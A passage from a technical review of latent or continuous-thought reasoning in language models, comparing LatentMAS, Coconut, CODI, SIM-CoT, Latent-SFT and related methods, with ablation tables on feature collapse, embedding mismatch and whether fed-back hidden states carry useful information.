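On Qwen3-8B, removing W_a raised accuracy by 17.3 points. This is good evidence that W_a was causing most of the harm in that model, as its poor fit would suggest. It is not evidence that the model reasons with its final states, because accuracy only returned to the level of the control with no latent positions, and zeros or noise did just as well. To show a benefit, the final states would have to give higher accuracy than both the control and inputs without content. A comparison of LatentMAS with and without W_a, like the one Zou and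 colleagues report, can't show this, however large the difference.

Passing noise through W_a first lowered the score by about five points. So the matrix can hurt results even when the vector contains nothing about the problem, but it hurt them much more with real final states.

Qwen3-4B was much more sensitive to its inputs. With noise, its mean accuracy fell to about 43%. It still solved about 88% of the GSM8K problems, but it scored only 25% to 27% on ARC's multiple-choice science questions, close to guessing among four options. Its own final states were far less harmful than noise, so the model evidently processes them differently from random vectors. But zeros were even less harmful, and the final states gave no gain over having no latent positions.

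The tied model is also the smaller one, so the experiments don't show how much of the difference between the two models comes from tying. The finding about Qwen3-8B doesn't depend on that comparison, because it comes from removing W_a within a single model. All of the results come from one training-free method, so they don't show what a model could do after being trained to use its states as input.

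### Longer loops and fading detail

If each latent step advanced the reasoning, more steps should help, at least up to a point. *LatentLens* reports these mean accuracies for different numbers of steps per agent:

| Latent steps | 1 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 79.5 | 74.3 | 72.9 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-4B without W_a | 78.6 | 75.1 | 73.7 | 70.7 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 64.7 | 63.5 |
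| Qwen3-8B without W_a | 81.9 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 81.5 | 81.3 |

A single step did little harm to either model. With more steps, Qwen3-4B got steadily worse with or without W_a, as expected, since W_a is nearly the identity matrix for that model. So accuracy can fall even when the output and input matrices match perfectly. The extra positions can't be the cause, since accuracy was still 78.9% after 20 steps with zeros. For Qwen3-8B with W_a, nearly all of the drop in accuracy came in the first ten steps. Without W_a, its accuracy hardly changed, as one would expect if the model was not using the vectors. Qwen3-14B with W_a did worst, falling from 72.1% at ten steps to 7.2% at 80.

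Probing results suggest one possible reason for the gradual decline. The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the subject of 191 graduate-level science questions from the agents' hidden states. The labels were either broad (physics, chemistry or biology) or one of nine narrower fields. They measured performance by F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the classes. A classifier with no information scored 6.1 on the narrower fields.

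At the Qwen3-8B planner's first state, the classifier scored 47.1 for the latent agent and 43.7 for the text-based one. When it received 20 consecutive states joined together, its score fell to 22.6 for latent steps but rose to 62.1 for text. Averaged over the agents, the 20 latent states kept 59% of the first state's margin over the baseline for broad subjects and 36% for narrow ones. On Qwen3-4B, they kept 83% and 57%.

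The 20 joined states include the first one, so the classifier still had all the information about the subject in the first state. Its score fell because the 19 later states gave it about 78,000 more numbers to fit on only 191 questions, without enough useful information to compensate. Text-based states added just as many numbers, but the classifier improved with them. The later latent states therefore probably contain less readable detail, but the experiment doesn't measure how much each one has lost.

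*LatentLens* hypothesizes that this explains the decline in Qwen3-4B. As the loop continues, the inputs would carry less information about the question but keep the length of a normal embedding, so they would act more like the noise that harmed this model.

### Why groups report different accuracies

The large losses in *LatentLens* conflict with the original results. Zou and colleagues report that Qwen3-14B did best with 40 to 80 steps, which is where *LatentLens* reports a collapse. The two papers also disagree sharply about Qwen3-8B on some benchmarks:

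| Qwen3-8B accuracy, % | MedQA | MBPP+ | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS, Zou and colleagues | 75.3 | 74.6 | 80.5 |
| LatentMAS, *LatentLens* | 66.0 | 26.5 | 29.9 |
| LatentMAS without W_a, *LatentLens* | 75.3 | 75.1 | 81.7 |

The published accuracies are very close to those that *LatentLens* reports without the matrix. The original runs may have left W_a out, which would explain the match. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, mention a default and an "aligned" version of the system's relay, and chose the default to match the original's main configuration. If the default omits W_a, the conflict over Qwen3-8B largely disappears. This is only a conjecture, and it doesn't fit the accuracy gains that Zou and colleagues attribute to W_a. It also can't explain the results for Qwen3-4B on MBPP+, where Zou and colleagues report 73.5% and *LatentLens* reports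 about 60%, with or without the matrix. Zou and colleagues tuned their settings, while *LatentLens* used 20 steps in its main comparison, and this difference could explain some of the gap.

A third group ran LatentMAS with eight latent steps as a baseline for *SkillMem*, a method for storing reusable instructions. On Qwen3-4B, LatentMAS scored 72.4% on GSM8K, while agents that exchanged text scored 89.4%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the scores were 18.0% and 29.9%. But on Qwen3-8B, LatentMAS beat the text-based agents on all six benchmarks, by between 0.6 and 5.1 points. No control used the same prompts without latent steps, so the gains can't be attributed to the latent steps. The results do show that the size of the harm, and which model it affects, depend on the set-up.

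### Swapping one problem's message for another's

Removing the latent steps shows whether they help overall. Another test is to give the answering agent a normal-looking message from a different problem. If accuracy stays the same, the gain can't come from anything the earlier agents worked out about the current problem.

Zhang and Emu ran this test on LatentMAS with 40 latent steps. They replaced the part of the cache that earlier agents had produced with one from a different problem in the same benchmark. This lets them split the total effect of a message into two parts. One is the effect that remains when the message belongs to another problem, and the other is what the correct message adds to that. The effects, in percentage points, were:

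| | Total effect of message | With another problem's message | Added by the correct message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |

On the competition problems of MATH-500, more than half of the gain remained when the message was about a different problem. The correct message seems to have helped Qwen3-4B, but not necessarily because another agent prepared it, since on GSM8K a message that the answering agent generated for itself did at least as well. The samples had only 40 to 100 problems. The 95% interval for the 6.7-point gain is 0.4 to 12.5, and the interval for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 includes zero.

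*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) reports a larger version of this test, with 500 problems and five runs for each comparison. Qwen3-8B scored 93.68% on GSM8K with either the correct cache or the wrong one. All seven comparisons on Qwen3 models ruled out a difference of more than 2.8 points, the margin by which Zou and colleagues say LatentMAS beats text-based agents. The correct cache had a detectable advantage in only one comparison, 1.5 points for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K.

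Their MedQA results show that a cache can help even when it holds no information about the problem. Qwen3-8B scored 64.2% with no cache from earlier agents, 74.8% with a cache from the wrong question and 75.2% with the correct one. Without the wrong-question test, a reader might have credited the 11-point gain to shared reasoning. Part of the improvement came from formatting. When the agent had no cache, the scoring software couldn't read 554 of the 2,500 answers, compared with 34 when it had the correct one.

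On these benchmarks, the answering agent can see the question and often solve it alone, so it may not need the message. Cheng and colleagues therefore built a task that it couldn't solve alone. The earlier agents saw four facts linking made-up names to made-up code words, and the last agent saw only a question about them. Qwen3-8B answered every question correctly with the correct cache, but scored 23% to 25% with a cache built from irrelevant facts. When it received another problem's cache, about 64% of its answers matched the facts in that cache, so it was clearly using the cache's contents.

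This success is weak evidence that the latent steps carried useful information. The invented facts were in the earlier agents' prompts, so their keys and values were already in the cache before the first latent step. The last agent could have found them with ordinary attention even if every fed-back state was useless. Both audits changed the prompt and latent entries together. Cheng and colleagues suggest swapping only the entries from the latent steps as the next experiment.

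## Collapse in trained loops and ways to repair it

Training a model to read its own final states doesn't always work either. When Liu and colleagues trained Coconut on three Llama models, it kept up with written reasoning at 3 billion parameters but fell 20 points behind at 8 billion. They trained every method on the 7,473 problems in GSM8K's original training set, with solutions in ordinary English. They then averaged accuracy over GSM8K and three other sets of arithmetic word problems:

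| Average accuracy, % | Llama-3.2-1B (tied) | Llama-3.2-3B (tied) | Llama-3.1-8B (untied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 29.9 | 50.5 | 61.7 |
| Coconut | 25.2 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| Soft Thinking | 26.4 | 44.5 | 66.0 |
| Latent Thoughts Tuning | 36.4 | 52.4 | 68.8 |

Latent Thoughts Tuning proposes its own repair for collapse. Soft Thinking feeds in a mixture of token embeddings, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities, and needs only ordinary training on written solutions.

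Coconut's average accuracy was lower with the 8B model than with the smaller one because of two of the four test sets. Its accuracy dropped from 61.9% to 38.8% on ASDiv-Aug and from 63.3% to 51.7% on MultiArith. On GSM8K, its accuracy rose only from 31.8% to 32.7%, while accuracy with written reasoning rose from 29.5% to 49.5%.

Liu and colleagues investigated what had gone wrong by generating six thoughts for each of 20 problems with the 8B model and plotting them along their principal components. After only two steps, Coconut's thoughts for different problems were at nearly the same point, which is called feature collapse. The term also covers thoughts that become nearly identical from one step to the next within a single problem. This is a milder fault because the repeated vector can still encode that problem's intermediate result, such as 740, which is impossible if the vector is the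 same for every problem. The plot covers only the 8B model, so it doesn't show whether thoughts stayed distinct in the two smaller models.

A collapsed thought should do little harm by itself, because the model can still use it as a pause token. Collapse can therefore explain why thoughts stop helping, but if the model does worse with them than with pause tokens, collapse alone doesn't explain it.

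### Mixing the state with predicted embeddings

Liu and colleagues blame the collapse on distribution mismatch. Their repair trains the model in three stages. The model first learns to write out solutions. In the second stage, the software runs the model over the training solutions and inserts up to two latent positions before each token to which the model gave a probability below 0.7. For the 8B model, the threshold is 0.6 and the limit is four positions. For example, if the model gave "740" a low probability in the multiplication problem, the software might insert two latent positions before that number.

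The input at a latent position is a raw hidden state in the second stage. The third stage replaces it with

next input = α h + (1 − α) e_pred, where e_pred = Σ p(w) e_w.

Here p(w) is the model's probability for token w after the least likely tokens are dropped, and e_w is that token's input embedding. The weight α is 0.6. The mixture e_pred represents the model's next-token prediction in a form close to the first layer's usual input, and h adds the context that the mixture leaves out.

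The argument that this reduces the mismatch is short. Let M be the convex hull of the embeddings, which is the set of all their weighted averages, and let m be the point in M closest to h. The mixture e_pred is also in M, so the point α m + (1 − α) e_pred is too. The fused vector differs from that point by α(h − m), which gives

distance(fused vector, M) ≤ α × distance(h, M).

With α = 0.6, the fused vector is at most 60% as far from the hull as the raw state.

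A fused vector can satisfy the bound and still poorly reflect the model's prediction. In the earlier two-token model, the state h = (0, 3) gave token A a probability of 0.998, and its distance from the hull was 2. The mixture e_pred is about (0.998, 0.002), so the fused vector is about (0.40, 1.80). Its distance from the hull is 0.89, within the bound of 1.2. But it contains over four times as much of B's embedding, (0, 1), as of A's, (1, 0), although the model was almost certain of A.

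Differences in vector length make this worse in real models. With the lengths that Su and colleagues measured in Qwen3-1.7B, the raw hidden state would contribute a vector of length 27 to the sum, and the mixture would contribute one of only about 1.2. The fused input would be almost entirely hidden state. Fusion may still help the model, but it doesn't place the input among ordinary embeddings, so the model must still learn to read the result.

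Liu and colleagues also derive a formula for the best α, which treats h and e_pred as two noisy estimates of an ideal input and penalizes distance from the hull. The formula gives a smaller α when h is further from the hull, so it predicts a smaller value for an untied model. They used 0.6 at all three sizes, so they did not test this prediction.

### Raw states did worse than pause tokens

The comparison with Coconut doesn't isolate the effect of fusion, because the two methods also differ in how much text the model writes. Coconut replaces the written solution with thoughts, while Latent Thoughts Tuning inserts thoughts into a solution the model still writes out. With Latent Thoughts Tuning, the 8B model generated an average of 167.5 text tokens per problem, about three quarters of the 220.7 it generated with written reasoning.

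The ablations make a better comparison, since they change the latent positions and leave the written solution in place:

| Average accuracy, % | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fused inputs | 52.4 | 68.8 |
| Raw hidden states | 44.4 | 45.3 |
| Pause tokens | 41.1 | 61.6 |
| Trained with fused inputs, latent positions ignored in testing | 43.3 | 62.3 |

Raw states did slightly better than pause tokens on the 3B model but 16.3 points worse on the 8B model, where replacing them with fused vectors recovered 23.5 points. This is some of the strongest evidence for the mismatch explanation, because the raw states failed even with a training signal close by. Many of the thoughts come just before a written token that the model is learning to predict, so they are much closer to the signal than the early thoughts in CODI are.

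The main text describes this ablation as using raw hidden states, but an appendix describes it as setting α to 0, which would remove the hidden state and leave only the mixture. The main text is more likely to be right, because its description matches the second training stage and because Soft Thinking, which uses only the mixture, scored 66.0% on the same model.

The Soft Thinking score also raises doubts about how much the hidden state contributes to fusion. At 8B, Soft Thinking came within 2.8 points of the full method, even though its mixture contains no hidden state and the model had never trained with such a mixture. Most of what fusion recovers at that size could come from moving away from the raw state rather than from the context that h adds. The hidden state may matter more at 3B, where Soft Thinking was 7.9 points behind.

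### What each repair keeps and discards

Fusion is one of several ways to repair the loop. Some change the vector fed back to the model, and one changes only what training requires that vector to contain.

| Repair | Next input | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned projection | A small trained network applied to h | Whatever training finds useful | Nothing in particular |
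| Mixture of embeddings | Σ p(w) e_w | The likely next tokens and their probabilities | Most of the context that doesn't affect those probabilities |
| Fusion | α h + (1 − α) Σ p(w) e_w | The mixture and the state | Nothing in particular, but much of the mismatch remains |
| Decoder for each step | Unchanged | The whole state | Nothing |

CODI's two-layer network is a learned projection. Liu and colleagues added a similar network to fusion on the 8B model, and accuracy rose from 68.8% to 70.3%. A projection can correct scale and direction together, but only if training finds the right mapping. A poor mapping can perform badly, as the fixed matrix in LatentMAS did.

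The mixture is the strictest of these repairs. In the two-token model, the less certain state h = (2, 3) gave logits of 6 for A and 4 for B, and so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The next input is then

0.88 × (1, 0) + 0.12 × (0, 1) = (0.88, 0.12).

This keeps the model's uncertainty. A different state, h = (4, 5), gives logits of 10 and 8. The gap is still 2, so the probabilities and the next input are the same. If the two states encoded different contexts, that difference would be lost in the fed-back vector. A real model has far more tokens than dimensions, and two different states will rarely produce exactly the same probabilities. But when the model is nearly certain of its next token, the differences between mixtures become very small.

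### Latent-SFT

*LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes Latent-SFT, a method for making such mixtures carry more than a guess at the next word. The method cuts a written solution into pieces of two or four tokens. An encoder, which starts as a copy of the language model, reads the solution and produces one hidden state after each piece. Latent-SFT turns each state into a probability for every token, then averages the token embeddings using those probabilities as weights.

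A second copy of the model must then write the rest of the solution from the question and the mixtures so far. An attention mask hides the written text that the mixtures replaced, so the mixtures have to contain the information required for the next steps. Once the encoder produces good mixtures, the model learns to generate them itself. At each latent position, the loss compares the model's predicted probabilities with the encoder's, so every thought has its own target, unlike in Coconut or CODI. Random noise in these targets discourages the model from memorizing them.

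On Llama-3.2-1B, averaged over four sets of arithmetic problems, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy, % | Reasoning steps per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 53.8 | 56.5 |
| Latent-SFT, two tokens per thought | 55.8 | 10.3 |
| The same, with raw hidden states | 47.7 | 10.1 |
| Latent-SFT, four tokens per thought | 52.4 | 5.6 |
| The same, with raw hidden states | 45.0 | 5.4 |

Raw hidden states lower scores by seven to eight points even though the model uses the same embeddings for input and output. On the 2024 problems of AIME, a difficult math competition for school students, they reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 19.2% to 7.8%. Like the 8B ablation by Liu and colleagues, this suggests that the form of the input matters, although switching to raw states also changed what the model had to learn.

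Removing the attention mask that hides the replaced text also lowered average accuracy, from 55.8% to 52.2%. Removing a second mask, which controls what the encoder's latent positions can read, lowered it to 48.9%, almost as far as using raw states did. Within a single method, changing how training shapes the thoughts can therefore lower accuracy about as much as changing the vectors themselves.

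Latent-SFT's lead over written reasoning is less certain. On AIME, written solutions averaged 4,016 tokens under a limit of about 4,000, so the limit probably cut many of them off. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) retrained Latent-SFT on Llama-3.2-1B in *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* and tested it on the same four kinds of arithmetic problem. It averaged 50.1%, while their written-reasoning model averaged 60.7%.

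### A decoder for each thought

SIM-CoT, the method of Wei and colleagues, leaves the fed-back vector alone. During training, it attaches a second language model, called a decoder, that receives one thought at a time and must write out the corresponding step of the solution. In the grass-cutting problem from earlier, the first thought would have to let the decoder write "4−2=2". The added loss has the form

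−Σ log p(written step k | z_k),

where the sum runs over the steps that have a matching thought. The decoder has the same architecture as the main model, which makes training considerably more expensive, but it isn't needed once training ends.

*Structural Process Supervision* compares a CODI-based version of SIM-CoT with several other methods. All the methods were trained on the 385,000 synthetic problems whose solutions contain only equations.

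| Average accuracy, % | GPT-2 | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 46.0 | 60.7 | 67.5 |
| Coconut | 40.2 | 44.9 | 10.6 |
| CODI | 45.6 | 55.0 | 58.6 |
| SIM-CoT | 47.1 | 56.5 | 61.1 |
| Prototype supervision | 50.0 | 57.7 | 62.3 |

The decoder added 1.5 to 2.5 points to CODI's accuracy. *Structural Process Supervision* proposes prototype supervision, which also provides targets for the thoughts during training.

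Accuracies for the same method vary widely between research groups. CODI averaged 55.0% here on Llama-3.2-1B, but Deng and colleagues got 14.3% when they trained it on the same model. A low score for someone else's method may mean only that the training settings didn't suit it. Comparisons within one method, such as swapping the vectors while keeping everything else the same, are more reliable.

### Does the failure need untied weights?

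Liu and colleagues attribute Coconut's drop at 8B to untied embeddings. But their only untied model is also their largest, so the results can't separate the effect of untied embeddings from the effect of size. In Latent Thoughts Tuning, the 8B model also spent only four epochs on the latent stages, while the smaller models spent nine at five times the learning rate. The 8B model might have done worse only because it had less training to adapt to a new kind of input.

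A more direct problem for this explanation is that, in the table above, Coconut averaged 44.9% on Llama-3.2-1B but only 10.6% on Llama-3.2-3B, although both models have tied embeddings. Liu and colleagues, however, found that Coconut nearly matched written reasoning at 3B. The two groups used different training data and settings, and these differences can evidently determine whether Coconut works on models of the same size and design.

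In *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs*, Kumar, Kaloga and colleagues (2026) used a simplified version of Coconut to train an even smaller tied model, Qwen3-0.6B, to feed back its hidden states. With a limit of 1,024 steps, it solved 5.7% of GSM8K problems, compared with 38.9% for written reasoning. It could have failed because its thoughts were built in a single pass over written text during training but generated one after another during testing.

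Coconut can therefore fail even with tied weights, though untied weights may make failure more likely. None of these low scores shows that the thoughts themselves had collapsed. Untied weights don't guarantee failure either. Hao and colleagues' own run on Llama 3-8B, which has untied weights, used one thought per step and scored slightly higher than the model that answers immediately.

### Collapse from missing supervision

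*Structural Process Supervision* instead attributes collapse to training that gives thoughts no targets of their own. As evidence, it compares the six thoughts GPT-2 produced for each of 100 GSM8K problems with one another.

With CODI, the thoughts fell into two alternating groups. The average cosine similarity was 0.69 among the first, third and fifth thoughts, 0.80 among the second, fourth and sixth, and only 0.25 between the groups. CODI's distillation loss applies only at the colon before the answer. According to the study, the loop had nothing else to guide it, so it settled into switching between two vectors.

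In SIM-CoT, by contrast, the last three thoughts had an average similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.59 for the first three. SIM-CoT matches each written step to one thought, but 99% of the training solutions have fewer than six steps, so the last thoughts usually have no step to encode. Their similarity is what we would expect if missing supervision causes collapse. Mismatch does not easily explain it, because the early thoughts pass through the same loop.

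Mismatch could still contribute, because later thoughts have also been through the loop more times. One could check this by adding supervised steps at the end, or by training on problems with exactly six steps. If the last three thoughts became as varied as the first three, the missing targets would be the cause.

These are also much weaker forms of collapse than the one in the 8B plot. A cosine similarity of 0.81 is an angle of 36 degrees, so the thoughts can still differ considerably. The comparison is also between steps of one problem, not between problems. In one example from the study, the correct working was 500 + 800 = 1300, then 1300 × 0.1 = 130, then 1430. When projected onto the vocabulary, CODI's second, fourth and sixth thoughts all favoured "130", which is an intermediate result in that problem.

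The repetition also did little obvious harm to CODI. On GPT-2, CODI averaged 45.6%, compared with 46.0% for written reasoning. Using six thoughts to repeat two vectors may be wasteful, but many of these problems have only two or three steps.

### Adding targets without changing the input

Prototype supervision feeds the state back the same way CODI does and adds a loss that connects the thoughts to the written solution. The six thoughts have to cover perhaps 20 or 30 written tokens, so the method can't match them one to one. Instead, it connects them through a set of learned reference vectors called prototypes, of which the GPT-2 version has 24.

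A small network maps each thought and each written token's hidden state into a shared space, where the software measures how well each one matches a set of prototypes. The loss then trains the thoughts to predict which prototypes the written tokens match, and vice versa. Early in training, the method favours matches between similar positions, so the first thoughts line up with the first part of the solution. This preference fades to zero by the end of training.

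With this loss, GPT-2 averaged 50.0% accuracy, compared with 45.6% for CODI, and neither pattern of repetition appeared. Since the model passed each thought to the next step in the same way as in CODI, this is good evidence that changing only the training targets can prevent repetition.

It is weaker evidence that missing targets caused the repetition. The method includes a balancing step that gives every prototype an equal share of the vectors in each training batch. This discourages the thoughts from all matching the same prototype, whatever the written solution contains. In an ablation without the prototypes and balancing, which still matched thoughts directly to written tokens, accuracy was 46.5%, less than a point above CODI. Most of the gain therefore came from the prototypes and balancing, so pushing the thoughts to differ may have helped more than giving them information about the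 steps.

Better supervision has also not closed the gap with written reasoning on harder problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems with long solutions, Llama-3.2-3B scored 21.0% with written reasoning, 8.8% with CODI and 11.0% with prototype supervision. Qwen3-4B scored 38.6%, 17.6% and 19.6%, respectively. Eight thoughts replaced solutions of well over 100 tokens in these tests, and eight may have been too few.

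### Drift and correct answers

If distance from the embeddings is what makes thoughts fail, thoughts that stay closer to them should lead to correct answers more often. Kumar and colleagues provide a test of this, using a method designed to keep the latent path near the embeddings of a written solution. At each latent step, a linear layer g predicts how far to move from the previous input:

next input = previous input + g(h).

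In Geometric Latent Reasoning, the training target for g is the embedding of a token in the written solution minus the embedding of the token before it. If a solution contains "37 × 20", for instance, the target at "×" is the embedding of "×" minus that of "37". The model takes a fixed number of these steps after the question and then writes the rest of its reasoning as text.

Its main benefit is shorter answers. With ten latent steps, Qwen3-1.7B solved 70.4% of GSM8K problems within 512 steps, while written reasoning solved 17.2%, mostly because it reached the limit before finishing. When the limit was much higher for both, written reasoning caught up and often did better.

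To measure drift, Kumar and colleagues matched each latent step to the most similar point in a written solution. They then took the cosine distance between the latent input and the embedding of the token at that point, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means perpendicular. At the last latent step, the averages were:

| | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.985 | 0.984 |
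| MATH-500 | 0.989 | 0.987 |
| SVAMP | 0.987 | 0.982 |

Drift was almost the same for right and wrong answers, and a regression over all 2,119 problems found no clear link between drift and correctness. Each standard deviation increase in drift was associated with 1.08 times the odds of a correct answer (95% interval 0.99 to 1.19). Correctness was associated with how far the hidden state had progressed through the written solution by the last latent step.

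These inputs were nearly perpendicular to their matched embeddings even when the model answered correctly. The model had trained on such inputs and could evidently use them. This counts against a simple version of the mismatch explanation, in which inputs work well only when they are near the right embedding.

The test can't show much more than that, because average drift only ranged from 0.982 to 0.989, leaving no thoughts close to the embeddings for comparison. The measure also uses only one token's embedding, so if unrelated embeddings in this model are close to perpendicular, as they are in some models, an ordinary embedding of a different token would also have a drift near 1. Cosine distance ignores vector length, so it wouldn't detect an input vector that was far too long. Kumar and colleagues suspect that drift is why accuracy falls with 80 or 100 latent steps, but they measured drift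 only in runs of ten steps.

A second experiment changed the direction of the steps on purpose, using 300 problems and the same trained model:

| Latent steps | Accuracy, % | Median total steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learned directions | 72.3 | 183.5 |
| No movement | 76.0 | 948 |
| Learned directions plus noise | 58.7 | 233 |
| Directions from a random layer | 53.0 | 315.5 |

Random movements of the same size as the learned ones lowered accuracy by 19.3 points. Staying still, which feeds in the same marker's embedding ten times, did not lower accuracy, but the model then wrote a long solution. An unfamiliar vector can therefore do damage that a familiar one carrying no information doesn't, much as noise hurt Qwen3-4B's performance in the *LatentLens* experiments and zeros did not. The learned vectors avoided most of the damage without resembling the matched embeddings, so an input's distance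 from those embeddings is a poor predictor of whether the model can use it.

### Supervised thoughts that still collapse

Vision-language models can be used to test the other explanation, because several of them have targets for their thoughts. In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026; a different Li and Chen) examined three such systems: LVR, Mirage and Monet. Training compares the thoughts of LVR and Mirage with features of an image that would help with the question, such as an enlarged detail. Monet's targets are the hidden states of a teacher model that can see such images.

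The study tested LVR and Monet on 100 questions from five benchmarks, including photographs, tables and scanned text, and tested Mirage on a separate set of planning puzzles. In all three systems, thoughts at the same position were very similar across questions, even for quite different tasks. They also became more alike from step to step within a question. LVR's thoughts collapsed by the second step and Monet's by the fifth. The models' image tokens and the hidden states behind ordinary text showed no such similarity.

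So giving each thought a target isn't enough to prevent collapse, and the kind of target probably matters. According to the study, Mirage compresses a whole image into a few vectors, which can blur the details that distinguish one image from another. Training a model to match vectors may also have a more general problem. If the loss penalizes squared distance and the model can't predict which target is coming, the best prediction is the average of the possible targets, which could be nearly the same for every question. An average is less likely to be enough when a decoder has to write "4−2=2" from the thought.

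Mismatch could also be at work in these models, although Miao and colleagues gained little by correcting the length of Monet's thoughts after training.

*VITAL* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a medical system, is a more hopeful case. It trained Qwen3-VL-8B to answer questions about scans after one to four latent steps, feeding back the model's raw hidden states. During training, a text decoder had to write out a reasoning step from each latent thought, and a second small network had to predict features that a separate medical image model had extracted from the relevant part of the scan. The decoder and the second network were removed after training.

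The trained model did better than the original on all seven test sets. On PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, it gained 13 points on questions with fixed answer choices. In the same study, training the original model on the same data with Coconut, CODI or SIM-CoT made it worse. On one set of radiology questions, the model trained with Coconut scored 58.8%, compared with 67.6% for the original.

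An 8-billion-parameter model can therefore learn to use raw states, at least for a few steps and with strong supervision. This counts against the idea that mismatch makes such training fail in any large model. But SIM-CoT also has a text decoder and failed here, so a written target for each thought doesn't seem to be enough. VITAL's gains in accuracy don't show that its thoughts stayed distinct, and part of those gains must come from training on 61,000 medical examples that the original model had not seen.

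### Separating mismatch from weak supervision

These results can be arranged by what goes back into the model and whether each thought has a target:

| | Raw state | Transformed state |
|---|---|---|
| No target for each thought | Coconut at 8B collapses; raw states in Latent Thoughts Tuning do worse than pause tokens | CODI repeats two vectors but is accurate; fused thoughts stay distinct at 8B |
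| A target for each thought | Monet collapses; VITAL improves on its original model; Latent-SFT loses about eight points | Latent-SFT with mixtures is accurate; prototype supervision removes CODI's repetition |

Comparisons across the rows support the mismatch explanation. In both Latent Thoughts Tuning and Latent-SFT, replacing a raw state with something closer to an embedding raised accuracy substantially. The evidence for weak supervision comes from comparisons down the right-hand column, where prototype supervision changed CODI's training targets but not its inputs, and from SIM-CoT's unsupervised last thoughts. The two explanations may well apply to different faults. Mismatch better fits the large losses from raw states, and weak supervision better fits the milder repetition between steps.

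None of these studies varied both factors in one model. Doing so would take four versions of the same training run, with raw states or mixtures as inputs and with or without a decoder for each thought. The decoder should read the hidden state before it is converted into an input, so that the target stays the same when the input changes. Latent-SFT's raw-state ablation did not do this. A fifth version with pause tokens would show whether any of the thoughts helped more than extra computation alone.

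The effect of tying needs to be tested separately, with model size held fixed. The tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B that Lopardo and colleagues studied would be a good start, although they were trained on different releases of the dataset. A second comparison could vary size within a family of tied models. Each version would need several random seeds, because Coconut's accuracy differs so much between groups.

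Mixtures of embeddings may look alike simply because a model's embeddings share a common direction, so their similarity alone would not establish collapse. A better test would take the hidden states before conversion, subtract their average, and then compare them. It would also measure similarity across problems separately from similarity across steps.

If mismatch is the main cause, raw states should collapse even with a decoder, mixtures should stay distinct without one, and the gap should be wider in the untied model. If weak supervision is the main cause, the decoder should prevent collapse for both kinds of input, and tying should make little difference. Or perhaps only raw states need the decoder, which would fit most of the results so far, including VITAL's, but would not explain Monet's collapse.

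## Whether answers depend on the vectors fed back

A model trained with continuous thoughts may beat one that answers immediately for four reasons:

- The training curriculum can improve the model, whatever goes in at the latent positions.
- The latent positions give the model extra places to compute in.
- Feeding each state back adds serial depth, because each pass starts from the result of the one before.
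- The vectors can contain useful information about the problem, such as the intermediate result 740.

Only the extra depth and the content of the vectors depend on feeding states back. Researchers try to separate the four by changing one thing at a time:

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Curriculum without thoughts, against no curriculum | The curriculum |
| Curriculum with pause tokens, against curriculum without thoughts | Extra positions |
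| Curriculum with thoughts, against curriculum with pause tokens | Depth and content together |
| A trained model with its own thoughts, against the same model with substitutes | Whether that model depends on what the vectors contain |

The effects of depth and of the vectors' content are hard to separate, because a pass can build on the previous one only through the information in the vector fed back. Replacing that vector with a fixed one at every latent position removes both.

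### Coconut with pause tokens

Hao and colleagues ran the first three comparisons themselves. These are their accuracies for GPT-2, in percent:

| Training method | GSM8k | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Pause tokens, no curriculum | 16.4 | 75.9 |
| Curriculum, nothing in place of the steps | 21.6 | 95.5 |
| Curriculum, pause tokens in place of the steps | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |

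On ProsQA, Coconut scores 0.4 points higher than pause tokens, which is within the variation between runs. On GSM8k, Coconut's continuous thoughts add 12.5 points to the accuracy of the curriculum alone. Pause tokens in their place add 2.5 points, so feeding the states back accounts for the other 10.0. Without the curriculum, extra positions did not improve accuracy on either dataset.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, trained the same two kinds of model and found a similar gap on GSM8k, with 26.4% for pause tokens and 35.7% for Coconut. So the loop does seem to help with arithmetic.

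How much it contributes depends on how good the curriculum is. iCoT, which deletes the written steps one token at a time, reached 30.0% on GSM8k and 98.2% on ProsQA. Hao and colleagues suggest that its finer schedule makes training easier. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) improved Coconut's schedule by mixing examples from earlier stages into later ones, with the weight of stage i proportional to i + 1. This raised accuracy on GSM8k from 34.1% to 41.1%. Changing the schedule alone can therefore add seven or eight points, nearly as much as the loop does, and a pause-token model might also improve with the better schedule.

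### Stopping the thoughts early

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested finished models instead of comparing separately trained ones. They inserted the end marker after anywhere from zero to five of the six thoughts and recorded the model's answer each time. For each problem, they found the smallest number of thoughts after which the answer no longer changed. For models that write out their reasoning, they removed whole steps in the same way. The table gives the average share of the reasoning that the model needed, in percent:

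| | Written steps | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k, GPT-2 | 99.3 | 69.0 | 53.6 |
| GSM8k, Llama-3.2-1B | 90.6 | 22.5 | 37.7 |
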